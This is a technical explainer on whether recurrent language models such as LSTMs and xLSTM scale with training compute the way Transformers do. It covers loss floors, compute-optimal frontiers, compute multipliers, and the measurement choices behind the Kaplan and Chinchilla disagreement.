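# Do recurrent models scale like Transformers? How held-out loss falls with training compute across architectures

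## What would it mean for two architectures to scale alike?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's performance to its number of parameters, the amount of its training data, and the computation used to train it. For language models the relation is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about the same fraction of the avoidable error. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported trends of this kind spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore use small training runs to estimate how well a large one will perform. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and that the law accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on an internal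 body of code.

Most of this work concerns the Transformer, an architecture from 2017. Before it, the standard design for text was the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, and a new generation of recurrent models has recently become competitive again. A recurrent model stores information about earlier text in a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer has access to every earlier word. It is an open question whether two such different designs follow the same law. If one is twice as efficient as the other in a small experiment, that factor of two may hold at every scale, or it may grow to 100 for large models.

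### Prediction, loss and compute

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 entries or more. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

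The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives 10.8. An average loss of 3 nats per token means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 5%.

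Held-out loss is this average on text not used in training, which guards against rewarding a model for memorizing. Kaplan and colleagues reserved about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens to measure it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used the smoothed training loss instead. There was more text than the models could get through, so each new batch was in effect unseen.

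Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions and multiplications. Most of them occur in matrix products, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore costs about 2N FLOPs per token in a model with N parameters. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice that. Training on D tokens then takes

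C ≈ 6ND

operations. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, and that is where recurrent models and Transformers differ most.

### How information travels from earlier tokens

In "the keys that she left on the table were", the choice of "were" depends on "keys", seven words earlier. Every architecture needs a way for "keys" to affect the prediction.

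An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers, a cell c and an output h. At token t it combines the new token's vector with the previous output h(t−1) and computes from them three gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate g for storage. The forget gate f scales down the old contents of the cell, the input gate i controls how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell shows:

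c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh c(t)

The multiplications are done entry by entry. Everything the network retains from a thousand earlier tokens has to fit into these two lists. The gates also depend on h(t−1) through a nonlinear function, so the computer must finish token t−1 before it starts on token t. This makes poor use of modern processors, which get their speed from performing thousands of operations at once.

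Linear recurrent models, among them Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and the mLSTM cell of the xLSTM architecture, remove this obstacle. Their gates depend on the layer's input at the current position and not on the layer's own previous output, and the new state is a linear function of the old one. In the mLSTM the state is a matrix S. Each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q, which are three short lists of numbers. Leaving out a normalizing factor, the update and the readout are

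S(t) = f(t) S(t−1) + i(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

output(t) = S(t) q(t)

The update stores the value under its key, and the readout returns mainly the values whose keys resemble the query. Because the update is linear, each token contributes a separate term to the state, and the computer can add the terms in any grouping. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) split the text into chunks of 64 tokens, process the tokens within a chunk in parallel, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. To generate text, they use the plain recurrence, whose compute per token does not depend on how much text came before.

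A Transformer's attention layers also compute a key, a value and a query for each token, but they keep all the keys and values instead of a running summary. For token t, the layer multiplies the query with every key up to that point, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The layer can therefore access a name from 5,000 tokens ago as directly as the previous word. During training, the computer can process all positions at once.

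The compute that attention needs depends on the number of comparisons. Attention scores token t against t keys, including its own, so a text of T tokens requires 1 + 2 + … + T = T(T+1)/2 scores. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token, so doubling the length only doubles its work.

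How much this matters depends on the model's width d, the number of entries in each token's vector. Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts imply that, for a context of T tokens, the comparisons add a fraction T/(12d) to the rest of the computation. At a width of 1,600, that is 5% for a context of 1,024 tokens and 85% for 16,384. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because they mostly worked in the range where it is small. Beck and colleagues kept it because the formula 6ND assigns the same compute to both architectures when they have the same number of parameters N and training tokens D, which hides the difference they wanted to study.

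Memory use follows a similar pattern. If keys and values have 128 entries each, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) stores 256 more numbers for each token. An mLSTM head of the same dimensions stores a fixed 16,513 numbers, so the attention head stores more from the 65th token onward. Hybrid models alternate the two kinds of layer.

### The law and its three constants

The standard form of the scaling law for compute is

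L(C) = E + A C^(−a)

where L is the held-out loss after training with compute C. The constant E is the irreducible loss, the floor that no amount of compute gets below. Even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several suitable words a writer picked. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. The value depends on the text and on the way it is cut into tokens: Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, list estimates from other studies between 1.68 and 2.01, and use 1.9 themselves.

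What remains after subtracting the floor, L − E, is the reducible loss. Taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − a log C

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The scaling exponent a is its slope, quoted as a positive number. With a = 0.10, ten times the compute leaves 79% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. With a = 0.07, ten times the compute leaves 85%, and halving takes about 20,000 times. Small differences in the second decimal place are therefore not small at all.

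The coefficient A is the reducible loss at one unit of compute, so its value depends on the unit and means little on its own. Changing A moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

In this definition, the exponent describes how the reducible loss falls with compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that studies that fit a power law to the whole loss, with no floor, nearly all get an exponent of about 0.05. This difference in fitting is one of several reasons why exponents from different papers can't be compared directly.

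### The compute-optimal frontier

Compute alone does not determine the loss. The same budget can pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 Transformers, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the results with a law in two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

(This A is not the coefficient in the previous formula.) The term in N is the loss due to limited model size, since even a perfectly trained Transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term in D is the loss due to a finite number of training steps on a finite sample. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

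Two models from their paper show how the formula works. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used similar compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Of Gopher's 0.30 nats of reducible loss, 0.25 come from the data term, because the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

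For each compute budget, some split between N and D gives the lowest loss. Plotting that loss against the budget traces the compute-optimal frontier. The frontier is the lower edge of the loss curves when many training runs are plotted together.

The exponent of the frontier follows from the two-variable law in a few steps, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out. Replace D by C/(6N), so that only N is free, and set the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero. The result is

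α A/N^α = β B/D^β

At the optimum, then, the size term and the data term stand in the fixed ratio β to α, whatever the budget. As compute grows they must shrink at the same rate, and this is only possible if N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either expression back into the law gives a reducible loss proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so that

a = αβ/(α + β)

or, equivalently, 1/a = 1/α + 1/β. With the values above, a = 0.154. The compute exponent is always smaller than both α and β, because extra compute has to pay for parameters and for data at once. It also responds sluggishly to either of them. An architecture that raised α from 0.34 to 0.40, an 18% improvement in how loss falls with size, would raise a by only 7%.

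Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a replication attempt, found that the published estimates of the two-variable law were inconsistent with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used to size Chinchilla. Epoch AI's own estimates agreed with that ratio. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget, and that developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for much longer.

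The frontier is the natural thing to compare between architectures. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling studies written for particle physicists, recommends fixing only the compute budget. Model size, amount of data, network shape, learning rate and batch size should all be free to vary, so that each architecture is compared at its own best settings rather than at settings that suit the other.

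### Parallel lines and diverging lines

Suppose two architectures have power-law frontiers with the same floor E. Architecture 1, the weaker one, has coefficient A1 and exponent a1, and architecture 2 has A2 and a2.

If both the exponents and the coefficients agree, the two lines coincide. The architectures then reach the same loss with the same compute, though they may still differ in speed or memory. If only the exponents agree, the lines are parallel, and the weaker architecture needs the same multiple of the other's compute at every scale to reach the same loss. If the exponents differ, the gap between the lines changes with scale. The architecture with the larger exponent must eventually reach a lower loss than the other, however poor its coefficient, so a design that does worse in every feasible test could still be better for large models.

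The compute multiplier puts a number on the gap. Let architecture 1 train with compute C. Architecture 2 reaches the same loss with some other amount C2, for which

A1 C^(−a1) = A2 C2^(−a2)

Solving for C2 gives C2 = (A2/A1)^(1/a2) · C^(a1/a2), and dividing C by this yields

M(C) = C/C2 = (A1/A2)^(1/a2) · C^(1 − a1/a2)

M is constant only if the power 1 − a1/a2 is zero, that is, if a1 = a2. Otherwise it grows or shrinks as a power of C. Gundlach and colleagues call the same quantity compute-equivalent gain and insist that it generally depends on compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, obtain it the same way, by inverting the two laws at a given loss. They describe the view that changes of architecture affect only the constants as conventional wisdom, but their own experiments provide evidence against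 it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the exponents matter. At 10^16 FLOPs, the stronger architecture has a reducible loss of 2.00 nats and the weaker one has 2.14, which is 7% higher. The stronger architecture's exponent is 0.10, and the weaker one's is 0.10 in one scenario and 0.07 in the other. If compute is measured in units of 10^16 FLOPs, these losses are the coefficients, A1 = 2.14 and A2 = 2.00, so (A1/A2)^(1/a2) = 1.07^10, or about 2.

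| Compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss, stronger | Reducible loss, weaker, exponent 0.10 | Multiplier | Reducible loss, weaker, exponent 0.07 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.00 | 2.14 | 2 | 2.14 | 2 |
| 10^18 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2 | 1.55 | 8 |
| 10^20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2 | 1.12 | 32 |
| 10^22 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.81 | 126 |

In both scenarios, the weaker architecture needs 10^16 FLOPs to match the loss that the stronger one reaches with half that compute. If the exponents are equal, this factor of two holds at every budget. If the exponents are 0.10 for the stronger architecture and 0.07 for the weaker one, the factor is 2 · C^0.3, where C is the weaker model's compute in units of 10^16 FLOPs, so it doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOPs, the weaker model reaches a loss that the stronger one would reach with less than a hundredth of the compute.

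The multiplier also depends on which architecture's compute is the starting point. The table starts with the weaker architecture at compute C and shows how much less compute the stronger one needs to match its loss. The multiplier is larger when starting from the stronger architecture. To match its 0.50 nats at 10^22 FLOPs, the weaker one would need 10^25 FLOPs, or 1,000 times as much. Both multipliers are correct, so a quoted multiplier is ambiguous unless the starting architecture is specified.

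How the multiplier changes with compute depends on the ratio of the exponents. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.09, it grows fourfold over six orders of magnitude of compute, so an error of 0.01 in measuring an exponent is enough to produce a false trend of that size or hide a real one.

### Curves that bend

All this assumes that the frontier is a straight line once the floor is subtracted, which may not be true. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that a scaling law can summarize observed behavior without fully explaining what causes it. Without that explanation, we can't be sure that the line continues past the last data point.

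*How to scale your HEP ML models* demonstrates the difficulty on a toy problem. Small networks learn to imitate a fixed network whose outputs carry noise of a known size, which sets the true loss floor at 0.01. The frontier falls steeply at first, then enters a long stretch that a pure power law fits with no visible curvature, and finally bends toward the floor. A fit to the last part put the floor at 0.0101, but the data within the power-law stretch gave no sign of where that stretch would end.

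A recurrent model could plausibly have a higher loss floor than a Transformer, because its fixed-size memory might run out of room. Researchers disagree on whether floors can differ between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor, or irreducible loss, as a property of the text that is the same for every model. When they fitted it separately for an LSTM and two Transformers, they got values close to 1.9 each time. *How to scale your HEP ML models* treats the floor as dependent on the architecture, inputs and optimizer, with the entropy of the data as a lower limit. Gundlach and colleagues' fits are weak evidence either way, because their models had at most 29 million parameters and losses still far above any floor.

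If the floors do differ, the multiplier is not defined at every scale. Suppose the weaker architecture in the example had a floor 0.3 nats above the other's. Once the stronger one had passed about 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, its loss would be below the weaker one's floor, and no amount of compute would let the weaker one match it. Gundlach and colleagues note in their definition that the compute-equivalent gain may be undefined where a method levels off.

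A bend in the loss curve can also have causes other than the architecture. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their own Transformer frontier, enough that projections from the smallest models differed from those based on larger ones. Dividing the compute budget poorly between model size and data can produce a larger bend. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that model size should grow with training compute C as C^0.73, much faster than the roughly C^0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of following Kaplan's advice, assuming that Hoffmann's law for loss as a function of model size and data is correct. The reducible loss becomes a sum of two power laws, with exponents of 0.248 for the size term and 0.076 for the data term. The steeper size term dominates below about 10^18 FLOPs, and the shallower data term dominates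 above. On a chart, this would look like the architecture reaching its limits, although the bend occurs only because the models are too big for the amount of text they are trained on.

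## What must be held equal for the comparison to be fair?

A scaling exponent is the slope of a line on a log-log plot, so it does not change if every run's compute is wrong by the same factor, but it does if the error is larger for small models than for large ones. Suppose a researcher compares two training runs that differ in compute by four orders of magnitude, but understates the compute of the smaller run by a factor of ten. The same fall in loss then appears to take five orders of magnitude, and an exponent of 0.10 is measured as 0.08. Real differences between architectures may be no larger than that. Several ordinary choices can cause this kind of error.

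### Counting operations

The formula C ≈ 6ND omits an attention term equal to T/(12d) of the compute it counts, for context length T and width d. This fraction shrinks as models get wider, so the formula understates the compute of small Transformers more than that of large ones. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 107% to the compute of a model of width 640 and 17% to that of a model of width 4,096. If depth grows in proportion to width between these two sizes, and training tokens in proportion to parameters, the formula gives a compute range of 4.8 orders of magnitude when the true range is 4.6. A true exponent of 0.100 would then appear as 0.095. A recurrent model has no such term, so the formula would not bias its exponent in this way.

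Leaving attention out of the compute count makes little difference at shorter contexts. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers of 16 sizes with a context of 2,048 tokens. Attention added between 10% and 21% to the models' compute, with no steady trend across sizes, and including it barely changed the scaling fits.

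Researchers who include attention don't all count it the same way. Porian and colleagues note that Hoffmann's team and the Chinese developer DeepSeek both assigned attention twice as many operations as Kaplan's team did. The first two probably didn't account for each token attending only to earlier ones, which halves the work. For the narrowest model in the example above, the two conventions differ by a factor of 1.5 in total compute. Instead of using a formula, Gundlach and colleagues ran a profiler, a program that records the operations a computer performs, on one batch and multiplied the count by the number of training steps.

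Architectures should be compared at equal compute, because matching their parameter counts instead can change which one does better. Kaplan and colleagues tested Transformers that apply the same layer several times to each token. These models did slightly better than ordinary Transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary Transformers with the same compute.

### Counting parameters

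A language model begins with an embedding table, which holds one vector for each entry in the vocabulary, and ends with an output layer, which computes a score for each entry. Looking up a vector takes almost no computation, but computing the scores takes a full matrix product. Each layer's parameter count is the vocabulary size times the model's width. The rest of a Transformer grows roughly with the cube of the width if its proportions stay fixed, so the vocabulary layers make up most of a small model but little of a large one. Not counting the embedding table, the output layer holds 94% of the 5.2 million parameters in Porian and colleagues' smallest model and 8% of the 902 million in their largest.

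Kaplan and colleagues excluded the vocabulary layers from both model size and compute because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. But for Porian and colleagues' models, excluding these layers understates compute by a factor of 16 at the small end and 1.1 at the large end.

The convention is even riskier when comparing architectures, because embeddings make up a different share of the parameters in each. The vocabulary size and widths that Gundlach and colleagues report imply that the embedding table holds about 94% of the parameters in their largest LSTM and 44% in their largest Transformer. Leaving it out would reduce the LSTM's parameter count 17-fold and the Transformer's less than twofold.

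### Context length

A longer context increases the compute a Transformer needs for attention, but it also requires a recurrent model to retain more information. Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's loss on a token falls as a power law in the token's position in the context, and that their LSTMs matched the Transformers only on early tokens. A short context, such as 100 tokens, contains only early tokens, so it hides both the recurrent model's weakness on later tokens and most of the Transformer's extra compute.

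No context length is neutral, and studies have used very different ones: 128 tokens in Gundlach and colleagues' runs, 1,024 in most of Kaplan and colleagues', and 8,192 in most of Beck and colleagues'. Results at one length may not hold at another. Beck and colleagues warn that their own losses at 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens are not directly comparable, because longer sequences have room for longer documents. In their experiments, the compute-optimal Transformer for a fixed budget became smaller as the context grew, while the best size for the recurrent xLSTM hardly changed. Choosing model sizes at one context length and reusing them at another therefore puts the Transformer at a disadvantage.

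### The assumed floor

The exponent also depends on what the researcher subtracts from the loss. Gundlach and colleagues' fit for a modern Transformer gives losses of 4.70 nats at 10^16 FLOPs and 4.16 at 10^17. With a floor of 1.9, the reducible losses are 2.80 and 2.26. Since compute grows by a factor of ten, the exponent is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio:

log₁₀(2.80 / 2.26) = 0.093

If no floor is subtracted, the same two losses give

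log₁₀(4.70 / 4.16) = 0.053

The reason is visible in the formula L = E + A C^(−a). Differentiating it shows that the slope of log L against log C has the size

a · (L − E)/L

so the exponent without a floor is the true exponent times the reducible share of the loss. That share is about 57% between these two points, and it shrinks as the loss approaches the floor. The two fits agree over the measured range and part ways outside it. At 10^24 FLOPs, the fit with a floor predicts a loss of 2.4 nats, and the fit without one predicts 1.8, which is below the assumed floor.

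Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found the same effect in real models. They refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly released series. Dropping the floor from the fit changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and raised its mean squared error almost tenfold.

Leaving out the floor also biases the comparison in favor of the weaker architecture. Suppose a recurrent model has the same exponent of 0.093 and the same floor, but 25% more reducible loss at every budget. Its losses are then 5.40 and 4.73, and fitting them without a floor gives an exponent of 0.058, against 0.053 for the Transformer. The recurrent model seems to be catching up, although the reducible loss of both models falls at the same rate.

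Using an inaccurate loss floor distorts the exponent less than omitting the floor. For the two losses above, floors from 1.6 to 2.2 give exponents from 0.083 to 0.106. If both architectures share the floor, changing it shifts their exponents by similar proportions. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the ratio of the LSTM's exponent to the Transformer's, which determines how the compute multiplier grows, stays between 0.70 and 0.74 over this range of floors.

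A researcher also can't borrow the floor unchanged from a study that used different text or a different tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues expect a change of tokenizer to rescale the loss by an overall factor. If a tokenizer with longer tokens raised every loss per token by 20%, the floor would rise from 1.9 to 2.28 and the exponent would stay at 0.093. A researcher who kept the old floor of 1.9 would instead get an exponent of 0.083.

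### Tuning each architecture

Poor training settings can also change the slope of the line, because they raise the loss by different amounts at different scales. Porian and colleagues improved two settings that Kaplan and colleagues had used: a long warmup (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero) and a single batch size for all models. Each correction lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small compute budgets and made little difference at large ones. Reducing the learning rate toward the end of training instead helped more as compute grew.

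Bad settings can therefore make an architecture's exponent too large if they raise loss most in its small models, or too small if they do so in its large ones. In the example with a floor of 1.9, an extra 0.1 nats of loss at 10^16 FLOPs would raise the exponent from 0.093 to 0.108.

The best learning rate and batch size vary greatly with model size. After a search of 642 training runs, Porian and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.013 and a batch of 20 sequences for their smallest model, and a learning rate of 0.0024 and a batch of 640 for their largest. Gundlach and colleagues searched separately for each architecture, trying eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, but trained each trial on only 5% of the usual number of tokens. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers but have published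 very little on scaling LSTMs.

The same caution applies to a network's shape. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. This is not evidence that shape is unimportant in recurrent models.

The best balance of parameters and data may also differ between architectures. Porian and colleagues cite work on networks made only of fully connected layers, in which the best model size grew as C^0.35, compared with about C^0.5 for Transformers. The scheme for setting initial weights and learning rates may matter too. When Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts both to the width of the network, the exponent for model size was about 0.5 instead of 0.35. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

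### The Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement

The best-documented case of measurement choices changing a scaling law comes from models with the same architecture. With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule, in which model size grows with compute as C^0.73, would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule increases both by a factor of about 3.2. Developers had followed the earlier rule in the meantime. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3 and Gopher each had only one or two training tokens per parameter.

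Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the cause was the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team had not adapted to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues tested this with more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. They first reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
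|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Output layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each budget | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Learning rate, batch size and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 and then applied a correction for batch size.

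Warmup had an effect because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than many small models should ideally have trained. Continuing to train them until warmup ended inflated the amount of data that seemed best at low budgets. The best amount of data then appeared to grow slowly with compute, so the best model size appeared to grow fast. The schedule's decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The last row comes close to their exponent of 0.5 without any decay.

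In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a simpler explanation, mostly by algebra. They started from Hoffmann's law for loss, rewrote it without embedding parameters, and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team trained. The relation between compute and the best model size was no longer a power law, but a power law fitted over that range of sizes had an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

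Both papers find that the vocabulary layers matter most, but they differ on how much of the gap those layers leave unexplained. In Porian and colleagues' runs, counting the output layer closed somewhat less than half of the gap. The papers differ partly because Pearce and Song aimed to explain the corrected value of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues aimed to explain the original 0.88. Porian and colleagues also used about a thousand times more compute, so their account of the training settings is more convincing.

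Barkeshli and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with two-layer Transformers and a context of 100 tokens. With embeddings included, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann's team had found. Without embeddings, the exponents were 0.74 for model size and 0.39 for data. The model-size exponent is close to Kaplan's, but the two add up to 1.13, while C = 6ND requires a sum of 1. They got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, and suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models.

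These exponents describe how to divide a budget, and the curve of loss against compute can look normal even when they are wrong. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the loss curves from the first and last rows of the table nearly coincided. Kaplan's settings raised the loss of small models, but his accounting understated their compute, and the two errors canceled. Extrapolation was a better test, because only the fully tuned runs followed a power law with a floor that predicted losses at higher budgets, including the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with about 8 × 10^19 FLOPs.

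### The spread of published exponents

Exponents for how the loss itself falls with compute vary just as widely, even though all of these come from Transformers.

| Study | Exponent | Floor (nats per token) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | none | WebText2 |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.092 to 0.106 | 1.68 to 2.01 | OpenWebText2, RefinedWeb |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1.9 | C4 |
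| Hoffmann and colleagues | about 0.154 | 1.69 | MassiveText |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.212 | 2.80 | FineWeb-edu |

The missing floor explains most of the gap between Kaplan's exponent and the others. Pearce and Song simulated losses from Hoffmann's law, left out the embeddings, restricted the models to Kaplan's sizes and fitted a power law with no floor. The exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan's team had measured before correcting for batch size.

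The difference between roughly 0.1 and 0.154 is harder to explain. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann's team used different data and a different tokenizer. That tokenizer had a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, compared with about 50,000 in the two studies with exponents near 0.1. The choice of models and fitting formula may also contribute. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's data separately for each model size, the exponent for the amount of data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas Hoffmann's formula assumes a single value.

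Barkeshli and colleagues' own exponent of 0.212 is the largest, although their models were tiny. Their floor of 2.80 nats is far above the others and probably reflects the limits of two layers and a 100-token context more than the unpredictability of the text. Subtracting a higher floor from the loss gives a larger exponent. If the floor is a free parameter in the fit, an architecture whose loss levels off early could therefore seem to scale better than it does.

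The gap between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the 0.026 that Gundlach and colleagues report between their Transformer and LSTM. Comparing a recurrent model's exponent from one paper with a Transformer's from another is therefore meaningless unless the floor, the tokenizer and the data match. In practice, both exponents have to come from the same study.

### A checklist for comparisons

A difference in exponent between a recurrent model and a Transformer deserves trust to the extent that:

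- both architectures learned from the same text with the same tokenizer and context length, and the researchers measured their losses on the same held-out text;
- the compute figures include attention, the recurrent update and the output layer;
- the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each architecture, at several sizes;
- at each budget they tried models both larger and smaller than the best one;
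- the difference persists when the assumed floor changes by a few tenths of a nat;
- each fitted line correctly predicts the loss of a larger model that played no part in the fit.

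## What did the first comparisons of LSTMs and Transformers find?

The early evidence comes from five studies published between 2017 and 2022, none of which meets every condition on that checklist. Some varied the amount of data, others the number of parameters or the compute. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from these different measures of scale. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues re-tested the question on text with LSTMs, and Beck and colleagues did so with a modern recurrent model.

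### Learning curves of recurrent networks, 2017

The claim that architecture moves a scaling curve up or down without changing its slope goes back to Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. The team, at Baidu, used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows. For each task, they divided the training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that gave the lowest validation error on each subset. The exponents below are the slopes of the resulting curves for their recurrent models.

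| Task | Model | Error measure | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | LSTM | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting words | recurrent highway network | cross-entropy | 0.070 |
| Predicting characters | recurrent highway network | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Translation | LSTM encoder and decoder with attention | wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2, built on LSTM layers | wrong characters | 0.299 |
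| Speech recognition | LSTM encoder, attention decoder | wrong characters | 0.296 |

A recurrent highway network passes its state through several nonlinear steps at every token, five in the word models. Despite this difference from the LSTM, its curve for predicting words was nearly parallel to the LSTM's. In their main text, Hestness and colleagues give both networks an exponent of 0.0656, within 1%, although their appendix has the slightly different values in the table. Even the gap between 0.066 and 0.070 would change the ratio of the two losses by only 2.4% over the 400-fold range of data. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than LSTMs with two, with the same slope. Changing the optimizer for the character models lowered the curve by about 5% and barely changed its slope.

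The evidence is narrower than the claim, because all the language models were recurrent and both speech systems also relied on LSTM layers. Hestness and colleagues did not test a Transformer, which was then only months old. Their method of fitting the curves also affected the exponent more than any change of architecture did. Two translation models of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when the fit allowed for a plateau. The exponent was 0.128 when they used the best model size for each amount of data and fitted the curve without a plateau.

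Equal exponents for data also don't imply equal exponents for compute. The best model size N grew with the amount of data D as D^0.69 for LSTMs with two layers and as D^0.78 for LSTMs with four. One pass over the data takes about 6ND operations, so the compute per pass grew as D^1.69 and D^1.78. If the number of passes stayed the same, the shared data exponent of 0.0656 would give compute exponents of 0.0656/1.69 = 0.039 with two layers and 0.0656/1.78 = 0.037 with four. Over six orders of magnitude of compute, that difference would double the ratio of the compute the two designs need to reach the same loss.

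### Kaplan's LSTM figure, 2020

Kaplan and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison. They trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same text and with the same 1,024-token context as their Transformers, and reported the results in a single figure.

One part of the figure, headed "Transformers asymptotically outperform LSTMs", plots held-out loss against the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. Another part plots the loss on each token against the token's position in the context. The LSTMs do as well as the Transformers on early tokens but stop improving before the hundredth token, while the Transformers continue to improve.

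This figure has no compute axis, and Kaplan and colleagues published no scaling exponent for LSTMs. It therefore does not establish that LSTMs follow the same compute law as Transformers with a worse constant, although commentators often cite it as evidence for that. The plateau occurs as a given LSTM reads further into a text, and it does not mean that LSTMs stop improving as they get larger.

The two parts of the figure are connected because the average loss weights all positions equally, and in a context of 1,024 tokens, more than 90% of positions come after the hundredth. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger Transformers gain more from each increase in context. If the loss of LSTMs of every size levels off early in the context, because they have to fit everything they retain into a fixed-size state, then the gap on late tokens should widen as models grow, and so should the average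 gap. The two architectures' loss curves would then have different slopes with respect to model size.

Parity on early tokens may make the LSTM look better than it is. Transformers trained with a context of only 8 tokens could beat the largest models trained with a context of 1,024 on the very first tokens, because they use all their capacity to predict them. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text might have a similar advantage.

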